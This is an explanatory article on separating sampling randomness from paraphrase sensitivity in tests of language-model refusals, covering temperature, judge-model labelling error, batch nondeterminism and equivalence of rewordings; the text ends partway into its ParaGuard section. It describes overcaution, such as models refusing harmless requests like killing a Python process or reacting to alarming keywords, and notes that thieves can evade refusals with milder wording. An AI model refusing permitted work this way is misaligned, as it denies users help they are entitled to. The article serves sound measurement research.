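# Separating Sampling Randomness from Paraphrase Sensitivity in Tests of Language Model Refusals and Judgments

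## What a consistency test measures

A consistency test gives a language model the same request in several wordings and checks whether the answers agree. Chatbot companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Safety versions of the test cover these refusals, or the model's judgments about whether an act is morally acceptable.

The training sometimes makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, quotes a model that answered "How can I kill a Python process?", a question about ending a running program, with "I'm sorry, but I can't help you with that request." Suppose the user then asks "How do I stop a running Python program?" and gets the right command. The word "kill" may well have caused the refusal, but there are other possible explanations. Chatbots choose their words partly at random,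 so asking the first question again might also have produced the command. The two questions also differ slightly in meaning: killing a process ends it by force, while a program can stop after saving its work. Or someone may have mislabelled an answer, for example by counting an apology followed by the correct command as a refusal. With only one answer to each wording, we can't tell which of these happened.

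Developers now deliberately leave some refusals to the model's judgment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith prefer judgment to strict rules, even at "some expense of predictability". Critics such as Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, in *Examining Constitutional AI*, respond that terms this vague can justify very different behaviour. It therefore matters whether a reported inconsistency reflects the model's response to wording or is an artifact of the test.

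### Prompts, answers and labels

A *prompt* is all the text the model receives, including any standing instructions before the user's message. A *paraphrase* of a prompt asks for the same thing in other words. Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The software that runs the model chooses tokens using a random number generator, and the *seed* is the number that starts the generator. Running the same prompt with the same seed and settings should produce the same answer, but changing the seed may produce a different one.

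Each answer needs a label before it can be compared with others. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) uses three. A *refusal* declines the request or steers the user toward safety advice instead, a *partial refusal* gives limited information with caveats or warnings, and *compliance* does what the user asked. Many answers fall between refusal and compliance. The annotation guide in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) gives the example "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews." The guide has annotators record how a reply opens, so this one counts as compliance, even though an automatic panel had already labeled every reply in the exercise a refusal. A researcher with only two labels has to count such an answer as either a refusal or compliance, and that choice can determine whether the model appears to respond differently to two wordings of the same request.

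A *moral verdict* is the corresponding label for a moral question, either acceptable or unacceptable, or a point on a scale between them. *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) reviews similar studies on privacy, which have models judge whether a flow of information is appropriate, such as a patient's medical data going to a doctor for a check-up.

Larsen's test produced 70,080 answers, too many for a person to read comfortably. Researchers therefore often use a *judge model*, a second language model that labels each answer using written definitions of the labels. A *flip* is a difference in label between two compared answers, and the *flip rate* is the share of comparisons, or of prompts, that show one. A flip rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher states what was compared. For example, Larsen counts a prompt as flipping if its label changes even once across twenty runs, which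 gives a higher rate than the share of random pairs of answers that disagree.

### One run is one draw

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, the sum runs over all tokens, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token. If only two tokens are possible after a prompt, "Sure" and "Sorry", and the score of "Sure" is higher by 1, then the probability of "Sure" is $1/(1+e^{-1/T})$. This is 0.73 at temperature 1 and rises to 0.88 at temperature 0.5, because halving the temperature doubles the effective gap between the scores. As the temperature falls toward zero, the probability approaches 1. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software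 takes the token with the highest score, which is called *greedy decoding*.

Repeated runs of greedy decoding usually give the same verdict but often give different text, although in theory both should be identical. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of greedy responses repeated exactly from run to run, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts flipped.

The model adds the chosen token to the text, scores the candidates for the next one, and repeats this until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Every prompt therefore has a distribution over complete answers, which are far too many to list, and each run draws one of them. The *refusal probability* of a prompt, written $p$, is the total probability of all the answers that count as refusals. It is the share of answers that would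 be refusals if someone ran the same prompt endlessly at the same settings. If the first token in the example above determines whether the model refuses, $p$ is 0.27 at temperature 1, 0.12 at temperature 0.5 and 0 at temperature 0. $p$ is defined for one exact wording at fixed settings, not for the underlying request, which people can word in different ways.

A thought experiment in Claude's constitution shows what $p$ means in practice. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". If $p$ for that message is 0.3, Claude refuses about 300 of the users and gives the other 700 some help, and nothing about the users explains the difference.

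Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object to the constitution's talk of judgment partly because a model's outputs come from probability distributions. They do, but that does not make every decision erratic. The model will refuse a prompt with $p$ at 0.999 almost every time, even if the wording of the refusal varies. For one of Larsen's models, 68% of harmful prompts received the same label in all twenty runs. The erratic decisions occur on *borderline requests*, those with $p$ far from both 0 and 1.

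Ahn and Yin (2025), in *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, name the two sources of variation separately. "Randomness inconsistency" is disagreement among repeated runs of one prompt, which they attribute to sampling and to small numerical errors in the computation. "Paraphrase inconsistency" arises because a new wording changes the probabilities. *Sampling randomness* therefore produces different answers even when $p$ stays the same, while *paraphrase sensitivity* in refusals is a change in $p$ caused by the new wording.

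A single pair of answers can't reliably distinguish sampling randomness from paraphrase sensitivity. If $p$ is 0.5 for both wordings, the rewording has no effect on refusals, but one answer to each will still get different labels half the time. If the rewording raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9, which is a large effect, both answers will be refusals 54% of the time and both will comply another 4%, so the model will appear consistent in 58% of one-shot tests.

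### From two answers to a changed decision

Studies that report inconsistency under rewording reason, usually without spelling it out, like this:

1. The two prompts ask the same thing.
2. The labels of the answers are right.
3. The labels differ.
4. They differ more than the labels from reruns of one prompt would.

Therefore the wording changes the model's decision.

"Decision" here can simply mean $p$ or, for moral questions, the probabilities of the verdicts. The argument is sound if all four premises hold, but a researcher can check only the third directly from the results.

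The first premise can fail even when two prompts share a topic and most of their content. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to tell people which common household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, since most people who ask are curious or want to stay safe. They want it to hesitate when someone demands step-by-step instructions for making such a gas at home. A test that treated the two requests as paraphrases would score the intended behaviour as a fault. On the second premise, Larsen's flip rate for one model was 32% with one judge model and 27.3% when another judge labelled the same answers.

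Many studies establish only premise (3). One otherwise careful example is *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* by Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025). They took 2,000 harmless prompts, generated five rewordings of each, and kept those that passed automatic checks on similarity of meaning, difference of wording and apparent risk. They then ran each prompt through the model at temperature zero and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "cannot". For every refused prompt, they looked up the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted. They call it "semantic confusion" when the model refuses one prompt but accepts similar ones. However, they searched all accepted prompts, so the five matches may not be rewordings of the refused one. Their phrase list would also count a reply that apologises and then helps as a refusal.

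They report no rerun of the same prompts, on the view that temperature zero makes the model deterministic. Greedy verdicts rarely flip, but the omission matters here because the Mistral models in their test refused only 4% to 5% of the prompts. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* reports run-to-run flips at nearly the same rate, though in a different test. When refusals are this rare, a few stray flips could account for a good part of the apparent confusion, and without reruns there is no way to know how much.

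Work on privacy judgments has a similar gap. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu list three things that can change a model's answer: running the same prompt again, paraphrasing it, and reordering the answer options. Several of the nine studies they review averaged over repeated runs, but none dealt with all three.

Premise (4) requires a *resampling baseline*, the flip rate from rerunning the same wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) states that when an experiment alters one detail of a prompt to look for an effect, the effect should at least exceed the variation from repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt. The corresponding statistical test assumes that answers to the altered prompt are interchangeable with answers to the original, then checks whether the observed gap is too large for that to be plausible.

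The baseline rate of label changes can be high. In Larsen's study, 18% to 28% of the harmful prompts, depending on the model, changed label at least once without any rewording. These figures can't serve as a baseline for a study that compares two answers at one temperature, because twenty runs at four temperatures give a label many more chances to change. But they show that "a quarter of prompts flipped" is, on its own, compatible with wording having no effect.

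*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared the correctness of answers to benchmark questions at temperature 0.7 and found that two wordings of a question disagree more often than two samples of one wording. Spreading five attempts over five wordings, instead of repeating one wording, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. These numbers may not carry over from correctness to refusal, but the design would.

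Sampling randomness can also hide an effect of wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared how much judge models disagree with themselves when their instructions are reworded with how much they disagree when the same instructions are rerun. Rewording reduced agreement on every task, but the measured reduction shrank toward zero where a judge's reruns already disagreed a lot, since little agreement was left to lose. A small gap between rewording and rerunning may therefore mean that the model is insensitive to wording, or that its answers vary too much between reruns for the effect to show.

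Passing all four premises shows that the wording matters, but not which part of it, and the guess about "kill" concerned a single word. *Compared to What?* therefore adds a second comparison, with harmless rewordings, and finds that some effects that clearly exceed sampling noise are no larger than what any paraphrase would produce. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) applies the same idea to single words. The study took harmless prompts that a model refuses and replaced one alarming word in each with an innocent synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. They would probably fall somewhat even without an edit, because a few of the prompts selected for being refused will have been refused by chance. But replacing an inert word changed refusals by at most 2 points, so the alarming word itself accounts for most of the larger drops.

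## Run-to-run variation and the temperature setting

A resampling baseline depends on the temperature, the kind of request and the number of runs. The October 2026 version of Larsen's study includes refusal figures relevant to all three. Larsen took 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), and never changed their wording. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0), so each model gave twenty answers per request. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial refusal or compliance. The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once.

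| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | All 20 runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Mean | 7.8% | 13.9% | 16.8% | 19.4% | 24.9% |

About half of the increase occurs between temperatures of 0 and 0.3, so a low temperature is not a close substitute for zero. Above 0.3, Llama's flip rate nearly doubles, while Qwen 3's hardly changes.

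The single-temperature rates belong to a test with five runs. If only two labels are possible and the model refuses with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs produce both labels is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If a model gives its more common answer to a request with probability $p = 0.95$, the chance that its answers differ between runs is about 10% with two runs, 23% with five and 64% with twenty. The baseline rate of disagreement should therefore be much lower than the table's in a study that compares one answer to each of two wordings, even with the same model and requests.

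The pooled column is higher than any single temperature partly because it includes more runs. Pooling also mixes sampling randomness with the effect of temperature, since $p$ depends on temperature, as in the earlier example of "Sure" and "Sorry". The pooled answers therefore include differences that no user would see unless someone changed the setting. Larsen lists the pooling as a limitation, and the single-temperature rates are a better baseline.

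### Which requests flip

Flips were unevenly spread across types of request. Larsen sorted the requests into types by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the most common label. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89.3% were unstable. The figure was 22% for hacking, 20% for misinformation and zero for the 15 requests about self-harm. Across all versions of the analysis, Larsen found at most about 125 unstable requests for any one model, so the copyright requests, an eighth of the test set, probably make up most of the unstable ones. A test set without the copyright requests would have given a noticeably lower flip rate.

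Larsen's explanation is that the models' training gives clear guidance on self-harm and much less on whether reproducing a protected text counts as harm. This is plausible, but the study did not test it, and the keyword sorting came after the fact. Requests containing words such as "bomb" or "hack" were slightly more stable than the rest, which fits the same idea, since an obviously harmful request gets a firm refusal.

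For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of one answer with the majority label of all five answers to the same request at the same temperature. They agreed for 98.7% of requests at temperature zero, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are a little too high because the majority includes the answer being tested. They also average over many requests that the model refuses every time. A model that always gave the same label to 70% of requests and chose between two labels at random for the other 30% would score about 91% on this test. A single run at temperature 1.0 may therefore give a fair estimate of the overall refusal rate but be nearly useless for a particular borderline request, and studies of rewording usually look for flips in borderline requests.

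All four models are small by current standards. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, tested larger and newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking them to answer 80 claims with a named fallacy, such as a personal attack. Each prompt ran five times at temperature 1.0. GPT-5.5 refused in all 1,200 runs where the prompt mentioned a political campaign and named the fallacy, and in none of the 1,200 where the prompt cast the model as a debate coach preparing examples for students. This contrast does not measure paraphrase sensitivity, because the stated purpose is part of what the user asks. The results do show that refusals can evidently stay consistent at temperature 1.0 if $p$ is close enough to 0 or 1.

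The same data show why an average refusal rate is a poor guide to $p$. GPT-5.5 refused requests for personal attacks at a very high rate and accepted most requests for the other two fallacies. Its average refusal rate of 32.8% on the plain requests therefore doesn't mean that it refuses each one about a third of the time.

### How much of the flipping comes from the judge

Larsen checked the labels in several ways, including having a second judge model, Llama 3.1 70B, label the answers of two of the four models. Its labels matched those of the first judge, Claude, on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62. Chance agreement is high because most answers are refusals. In the most common disagreement, Llama labelled an answer a refusal and Claude labelled it a partial refusal.

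Keeping only the responses on which both judges agreed lowered the pooled flip rate for these two models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this difference does not measure the amount of judge error. The filter keeps any mistakes that both judges make, and it removes responses that are hard to label because they fall between a refusal and an answer.

The number of labels affects the flip rate about as much as the choice of judge does. The mean pooled flip rate for the four models falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial refusals count as compliance, and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. For more than half of the flipping requests, then, the label moved only between refusal and partial refusal.

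Answers that match character for character give the clearest test of the judge's consistency, because any difference in their labels must come from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text in all five runs for 643 requests, and the Claude judge gave mixed labels to only one of them. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same text in all five runs for 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to nine. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

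Those nine are a minimum, because the check cannot detect judge errors on requests where the text varied. Qwen 2.5 had 81 flips at temperature zero. If the judge were equally unreliable on all 876 requests, it would produce about 51 flips even if the model's behaviour never changed. The judge's error rate may differ on the other requests, since texts that repeat exactly may be easier or harder to label. Still, the judge quite possibly caused most of this model's flips at temperature zero. The same calculation for Llama gives one or two flips out of about 45.

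### Why temperature zero does not always repeat

Some of the remaining flips come from the model, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round results, and a sum can depend on the order of addition. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A model computes each token's score from a huge number of sums, so adding in a different order can change the last digits of the score.

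The order of additions can change between two runs of one prompt because a server handles many users' requests together, in a *batch*, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed that the calculations behind a model's answer repeat exactly if the computer processes exactly the same set of requests. It also showed that the main cause of the variation is not the one commonly given, which is that the many processors inside a graphics chip may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

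To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large Qwen model. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that. When the company replaced the software's routines with *batch-invariant* ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a standard workload.

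Setting a seed does not help with variation caused by differences in the arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that these differences must be fixed in the serving software.

The disturbances are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model writing a recipe that has reached the words "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a small rounding difference can reverse their order, and the model then writes the rest of the recipe around the new ingredient.

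Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two best token scores have to be for batching to change which token scores highest. They ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and compared its top-scoring token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed the token at 62 positions (0.19%), and at all 62 the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, which confirms that batching was responsible.

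At a rate of 0.19% per token, an answer of 300 tokens would have a 43% chance of diverging somewhere if each token carried that risk independently. The number format also affects the rate. In a later run on one machine, the coarse 16-bit format bfloat16 gave 320 changed tokens, a finer 16-bit format gave 45, and 32-bit numbers gave none. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found that the effect disappeared at certain text lengths, because the software happened to use the same order of addition for every batch size. A researcher who tested only at one of those lengths would wrongly conclude that temperature zero is always repeatable.

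### How often batching changes a refusal

Responses with different wording usually reflect the same decision. For example, all 1,000 Feynman responses answered the question. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, measured how often batching reverses a refusal. In this paired test, each safety prompt runs under two or more batch conditions at temperature zero, and the researcher compares the labels. Kadadekar also ran ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control, to see whether batching affects refusals in particular or slightly disturbs all answers.

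On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the label changed for 0.51% of safety answers and 0.14% of control answers. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently and the automatic scorer had missed it. The corrected rate is about 0.16%. A larger test with 15 models found almost equal rates for safety and control prompts, so it did not confirm that refusals are especially prone to change. The rate of safety label changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and the models whose texts changed most under batching also had the most label changes.

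To confirm the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspicious cases. Of these, 22 flipped again with the standard software and none with batch-invariant routines. This is strong evidence about the mechanism, but only for one software version on one type of chip. One person did all the hand-checking, and the study did not cover very large models or sampling at higher temperatures.

Kadadekar's 0.16% is far below the 5% to 12% that Larsen found at temperature zero, but the two figures do not conflict, because Larsen counted any change among five runs, used three labels instead of two, included many copyright requests and relied on a judge that sometimes contradicts itself. A hand-checked comparison of two runs removes most of these sources of flips. For models that answer directly, the true baseline flip rate for one pair of greedy answers is probably well under 1% on typical safety prompts, though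 it must be higher for near-ties.

*GYROval* (2026) tests models' cultural values by having them choose between two options in a short scenario. It found that repeated runs at temperature zero agreed 91.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, with a median near 99.5%.

### Does greedy decoding isolate the effect of wording?

If reruns at temperature zero almost always agree, researchers could skip them and attribute every difference between two greedy answers to the wording. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) defend this approach in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*. Their measure takes several paraphrases of a prompt, decodes each one greedily and reports the share of answers that match the most common answer. They argue that greedy decoding "removes sampling noise entirely", so any remaining disagreement must come from the model's internal response to the wording. For a very small Qwen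 model, the share was only 23.8%.

Without random draws, a researcher needs far fewer runs, and a flip that persists when both wordings are run again shows that the wording changed the model's scores. But Flouro and Chadwick's procedure has no step for rerunning an unchanged prompt, and numerical variation can be large if answers have to match word for word. Under that requirement, the Feynman prompt would score 7.8% over 1,000 runs with no rewording.

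Batch-invariant software could solve that problem, but a greedy answer would still show only which option is more likely, not by how much. Suppose again that the first token decides whether the model refuses, and take $p$ at temperature 1.

In one case, a rewording moves $p$ from 0.52 to 0.48. The greedy answer flips from refusal to compliance, which is the largest change a greedy test can record. At temperature 1, however, the difference is small: if 100 users send each wording, about 52 get a refusal with the original and 48 with the paraphrase. The refusal token's score is 0.08 higher than the compliance token's before the rewording and 0.08 lower after it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching typically shifts such gaps by about 0.08 in the bfloat16 format, so a busier server could have produced the same flip.

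In the other case, the rewording moves $p$ from 0.95 to 0.55. Refusal is still more likely, so the greedy answer doesn't change and the measured consistency is perfect. But the share of users who get help rises from 5% to 45%. The gap between the scores shrinks from 2.94 to 0.20, a change 17 times as large as the one that flipped the answer. Sampling twenty answers to each wording would usually reveal this change, but almost never the move from 0.52 to 0.48.

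The number of greedy flips therefore depends both on how strongly wording affects the model and on how many requests it is about equally likely to refuse or comply with. A model with many such borderline requests will look sensitive to wording even if each rewording has only a slight effect. The problem is small for clear-cut requests. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested whether greedy refusals persist when the model samples at temperature 2.0, far above normal settings, and found that 84% to 98% did, depending on the model. The greedy answer is a good guide to what the model usually does with most harmful prompts, but a poor one for borderline requests.

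We have assumed so far that the first token determines the decision. In real answers it often does not, and choosing the most probable token at each step may then lead to the model's less likely decision. Suppose a model can open with "Sure" (probability 0.4), which always leads to compliance, or with "Sorry" (0.3) or "Unfortunately" (0.3), which always lead to a refusal. The model refuses 60% of the time when it samples at temperature 1, but its greedy answer begins with "Sure" and complies. If a paraphrase changed the probabilities of "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" to 0.5 and 0.1, the greedy answer would flip to a refusal while the refusal probability $p$ stayed at 0.6.

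This matters most for models that reason before they answer. Such a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, and many different lines of thought can lead to a refusal or to an answer, but greedy decoding follows only one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, rounding differences in early tokens can grow into entirely different chains of thought and change the accuracy of the final answers. A paraphrase disturbs the early tokens much more than rounding does, so it may lead the model to a different line of thought and reverse the greedy decision, even if the share of all lines of thought that end in refusal has not changed. The wording then in effect acts as a random seed, and the test results still contain the randomness that greedy decoding was supposed to remove.

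### Error or behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether variation between runs is a fault. Thinking Machines Lab treats different answers at temperature zero as a problem to solve, and calls it "defeatism" to think that a little more randomness does no harm in a system that is already probabilistic. Joshi and colleagues argue instead that a model is a probability distribution over answers, and that reducing it to one fixed answer per prompt hides both its uncertainty and its rare failures.

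They disagree less than it first appears, because batch-invariant software removes numerical variation but leaves sampling in place. A developer can use it at temperature 1, where the model still draws from its full range of answers and reusing a seed repeats the draw. Joshi and colleagues also separate deliberate sampling from unintended numerical variation, and they distinguish between identical text, a stable distribution of answers, and answers whose meaning is stable. A test of wording can do without identical text, but it needs a stable distribution, since $p$ would otherwise drift between the runs of one wording and the runs of the other.

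Joshi and colleagues disagree with the case for determinism over risk, arguing that greedy tests systematically underestimate unsafe behaviour. Average rates in other studies give this claim only limited support at ordinary temperatures. In Larsen's data, the compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, although Larsen suspects that some of those answers were too incoherent to count as help. Greedy decoding does, however, hide which requests the model responds to inconsistently.

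Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, treats run-to-run variation as a behaviour to measure. Broadwater adapts a method from the stress testing of electronic parts, running the same prompt many times and counting the failures to estimate the probability that a single answer fails. The study tested four models on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories, with 100 runs per prompt at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Multiplying the failure probability at temperature zero by the number of queries gives about 19,500 expected failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma 3N E4B and 7,800 for GPT-OSS 20B. The two models had scored almost the same, 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1, on a conventional test with three runs per prompt.

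Broadwater concludes that the repeated runs exposed failures that the short test had missed, but the number of runs can't be the whole explanation. Averages over three runs and over 100 runs estimate the same quantity, and the second is only more precise. Scoring explains part of the gap. The short test gave half a point to answers that avoided a harmful request without explicitly refusing it, while the long test counted them as complete failures. But even with half points, Gemma's answers in the long test would average 0.876, well below 0.978. Something else must have differed between the tests, perhaps how the answers were produced or labelled.

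The totals also depend heavily on the definition of failure. Counting only harmful answers, Broadwater gets about 5,400 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 1,300 for GPT-OSS. All these totals apply to queries like the test prompts, not to ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless.

Repeated runs are still the only way to find out how failures are distributed. A failure rate of 20% could mean that a model always fails on one prompt in five, or that it fails on every prompt a fifth of the time. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only in the second is the result for a given prompt uncertain. The average failure rate can therefore stay the same while the model's behaviour becomes less predictable. For three of Broadwater's four models, the failure rate barely changed between temperatures 0 and 0.8. Larsen's flip rates roughly doubled over the same range, although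 the two studies used different prompts and mostly different models.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. A prompt that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing no failures in 100 independent runs, so a clean record of that length does not rule out a 3% failure rate. At temperature zero, the runs are mostly near-copies of each other, so 100 of them provide much less information than 100 independent runs would. Broadwater acknowledges that independence is only an approximation.

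Whether sampling variation counts as error therefore depends on what the researcher wants to know. For someone estimating the effect of wording, it is noise, and more runs reduce it. The standard error of a refusal probability $p$ estimated from $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $p$ is 0.5, that is 22 percentage points with five runs, 11 with twenty and 5 with a hundred. With enough runs, the researcher can show that a paraphrase has no effect on $p$.

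That finding is little help to a user who gets only one answer. If $p$ is 0.5 for both wordings, the user still has an even chance of a refusal. For this user, the variation is part of how the product behaves, and the relevant $p$ is the one at the settings the company uses. Those settings rarely include a temperature of zero, and some newer models no longer let developers set the temperature. For this reason, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran every model at its provider's default settings. The amount of variation still differed widely between models. Among pairs of final replies from the same test condition, 23.3% were identical for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.9% for GPT-5 mini, compared with less than 0.7% for every other model. A baseline measured on one model at its defaults may therefore be badly wrong for another.

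## When two wordings ask the same thing

Knowing how much a model's answers vary at one wording helps only if the other wording asks for the same thing. Premise (1) of the argument for a changed decision was that it does, and this can be true in a weaker or a stronger sense.

Two prompts have *strict equivalence* if they have the same content, so a complete answer to one also answers the other. They have *decision-relevant equivalence* if they also give the same evidence about the asker's purpose. Strict equivalence is enough for a question about the boiling point of water, since the right answer does not depend on who wants it. A decision to refuse can depend on who is asking. In moral questions, the wording can also hint at facts. "She left her father in a care home" and "She abandoned her father in a care home" may describe the same event, but a reader of the second will suspect that she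 stopped visiting.

### Kinds of rewording

The table shows five ways to change the request "How do I open a locked car without the key?"

| Change | New wording | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | "How do I open a locked vehicle without the key?" | Very little |
| Register | "hey whats the trick to opening a locked car w/o the key" | The asker's likely age or manner |
| Narrator | "My neighbour wants to open a locked car without the key. How would she do it?" | Who will act on the answer |
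| Added detail | "How do I open my locked car without the key?" | The asker now claims to own the car |
| Answering instructions | "How do I open a locked car without the key? Reply with the steps only." | Whether the model can add a warning or ask a question |

Changing the narrator can matter even when the events stay the same, as when a study retells a moral dilemma from Reddit in another person's voice. Readers may trust an onlooker's account more than one from the person who wants to be excused.

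Removed details are easy to miss because the shorter prompt often reads like a summary of the longer one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) had a language model rewrite phrases from refused requests at three distances from the original. In its example, the mildest rewrite changes only the wording. The next drops "legally", and the most distant also drops the filing cabinet the request was about. A model that helps with the "legally" version and refuses the version without it has responded to a real difference in what was asked.

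Changes to the answering instructions need separate treatment. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested how consistently judge models score texts after small edits to the judges' instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks, or synonyms for five verbs or adjectives. They excluded full rewording and reordering, reasoning that these in effect create "a new measurement instrument". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives some support for this caution. Its machine-reworded instructions scored high on automatic similarity, but human raters gave them an average of only 76 out of 100 for requiring the same evaluation task. The study counts this as high equivalence, but some flips could still come from a changed task.

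### When a harsher word is evidence

Suppose someone asks "How do I break into a locked car?" instead. People locked out of their own cars talk this way, and the useful answer is the same, so the two questions are about as equivalent as everyday language allows. But different people tend to choose different words. If 1% of askers are thieves, and half of the thieves but only a tenth of the other askers write "break into", then thieves make up about 5% of the people who send the harsher wording and 0.6% of those who send the milder one.

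A careful locksmith who received both messages could reasonably answer the milder one and ask the other sender for proof of ownership. A model that does something similar is sensitive to paraphrase, because the wording changed its refusal probability $p$, but the change may reflect good judgment. The thought experiment in Claude's constitution, about 1,000 users who all send the same message, leads to the same conclusion. Different groups of people send the two wordings, and the best policy for one group may not be the best for the other.

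The other 95% can reasonably object that an owner who writes "break into" means the same thing as one who writes "open" but gets worse treatment because of a verb. Thieves can avoid the refusal by choosing the milder verb, and once enough of them do, the harsh wording no longer identifies them. The refusals then fall mostly on honest people who write bluntly. On this view, users who mean the same thing should get the same treatment, and when the intent is unclear, the model should ask the same question whichever verb the user chose.

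The disagreement is about how much evidence a word must provide, and how serious the possible harm must be, before it is fair to treat two wordings differently. Advice on opening a car is easy to find, so a refusal is probably not justified even if 5% of the people asking are thieves. A refusal might be justified if 5% of the people asking about an obscure toxin are poisoners. Counting flips cannot settle where to draw the line. If a study's pairs are only strictly equivalent, a flip can show that the wording matters, but calling it a fault requires either decision-relevant equivalence or an argument that the extra evidence is too weak to count.

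Defending flips as good judgment also requires assuming that models read words as a careful person would, and *Which Words a Model Fears* gives some reason to doubt that. In one small Qwen model, adding a word that suggests an educational or professional purpose did not lower refusals. Adding words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse lowered refusals by 30 percentage points, compared with neutral words of the same length. Asking for a whimsical answer changes the request, so this was not a test of paraphrases. Still, a reader looking for evidence of purpose would have reacted more to "professional" than to "whimsical".

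In the same study's experiment with innocent synonyms, two judge models checked whether softening a keyword changed the request. One accepted 61% of the prompt pairs as the same request, and the other accepted 79%. When the edit replaced an inert word, they accepted 86% and 97%, so softening a keyword changes the request more often than an ordinary synonym swap does. Among the pairs both judges accepted, softening still lowered refusals by 2 to 16 points, depending on the model, compared with 3 to 28 points for all pairs. The alarming word therefore affects refusals even when both judges see the same request, although a changed request may partly explain some of the largest drops. A later experiment chose the words and their substitutes from a ranking of how strongly each word pushes a model toward refusal. The judges accepted only 33% and 53% of those pairs, but refusals still fell by 5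 to 20 points among the pairs both accepted.

### ParaGuard

ParaGuard is Anonto and colleagues' collection of reworded prompts. They took 2,000 seed prompts from three public test sets (OR-Bench, USEBench and PHTest) and reworded them in four ways: replacing words, changing the register, softening or hardening keywords, and rewriting more freely while keeping the intent. The three automatic checks, or gates, worked as follows.

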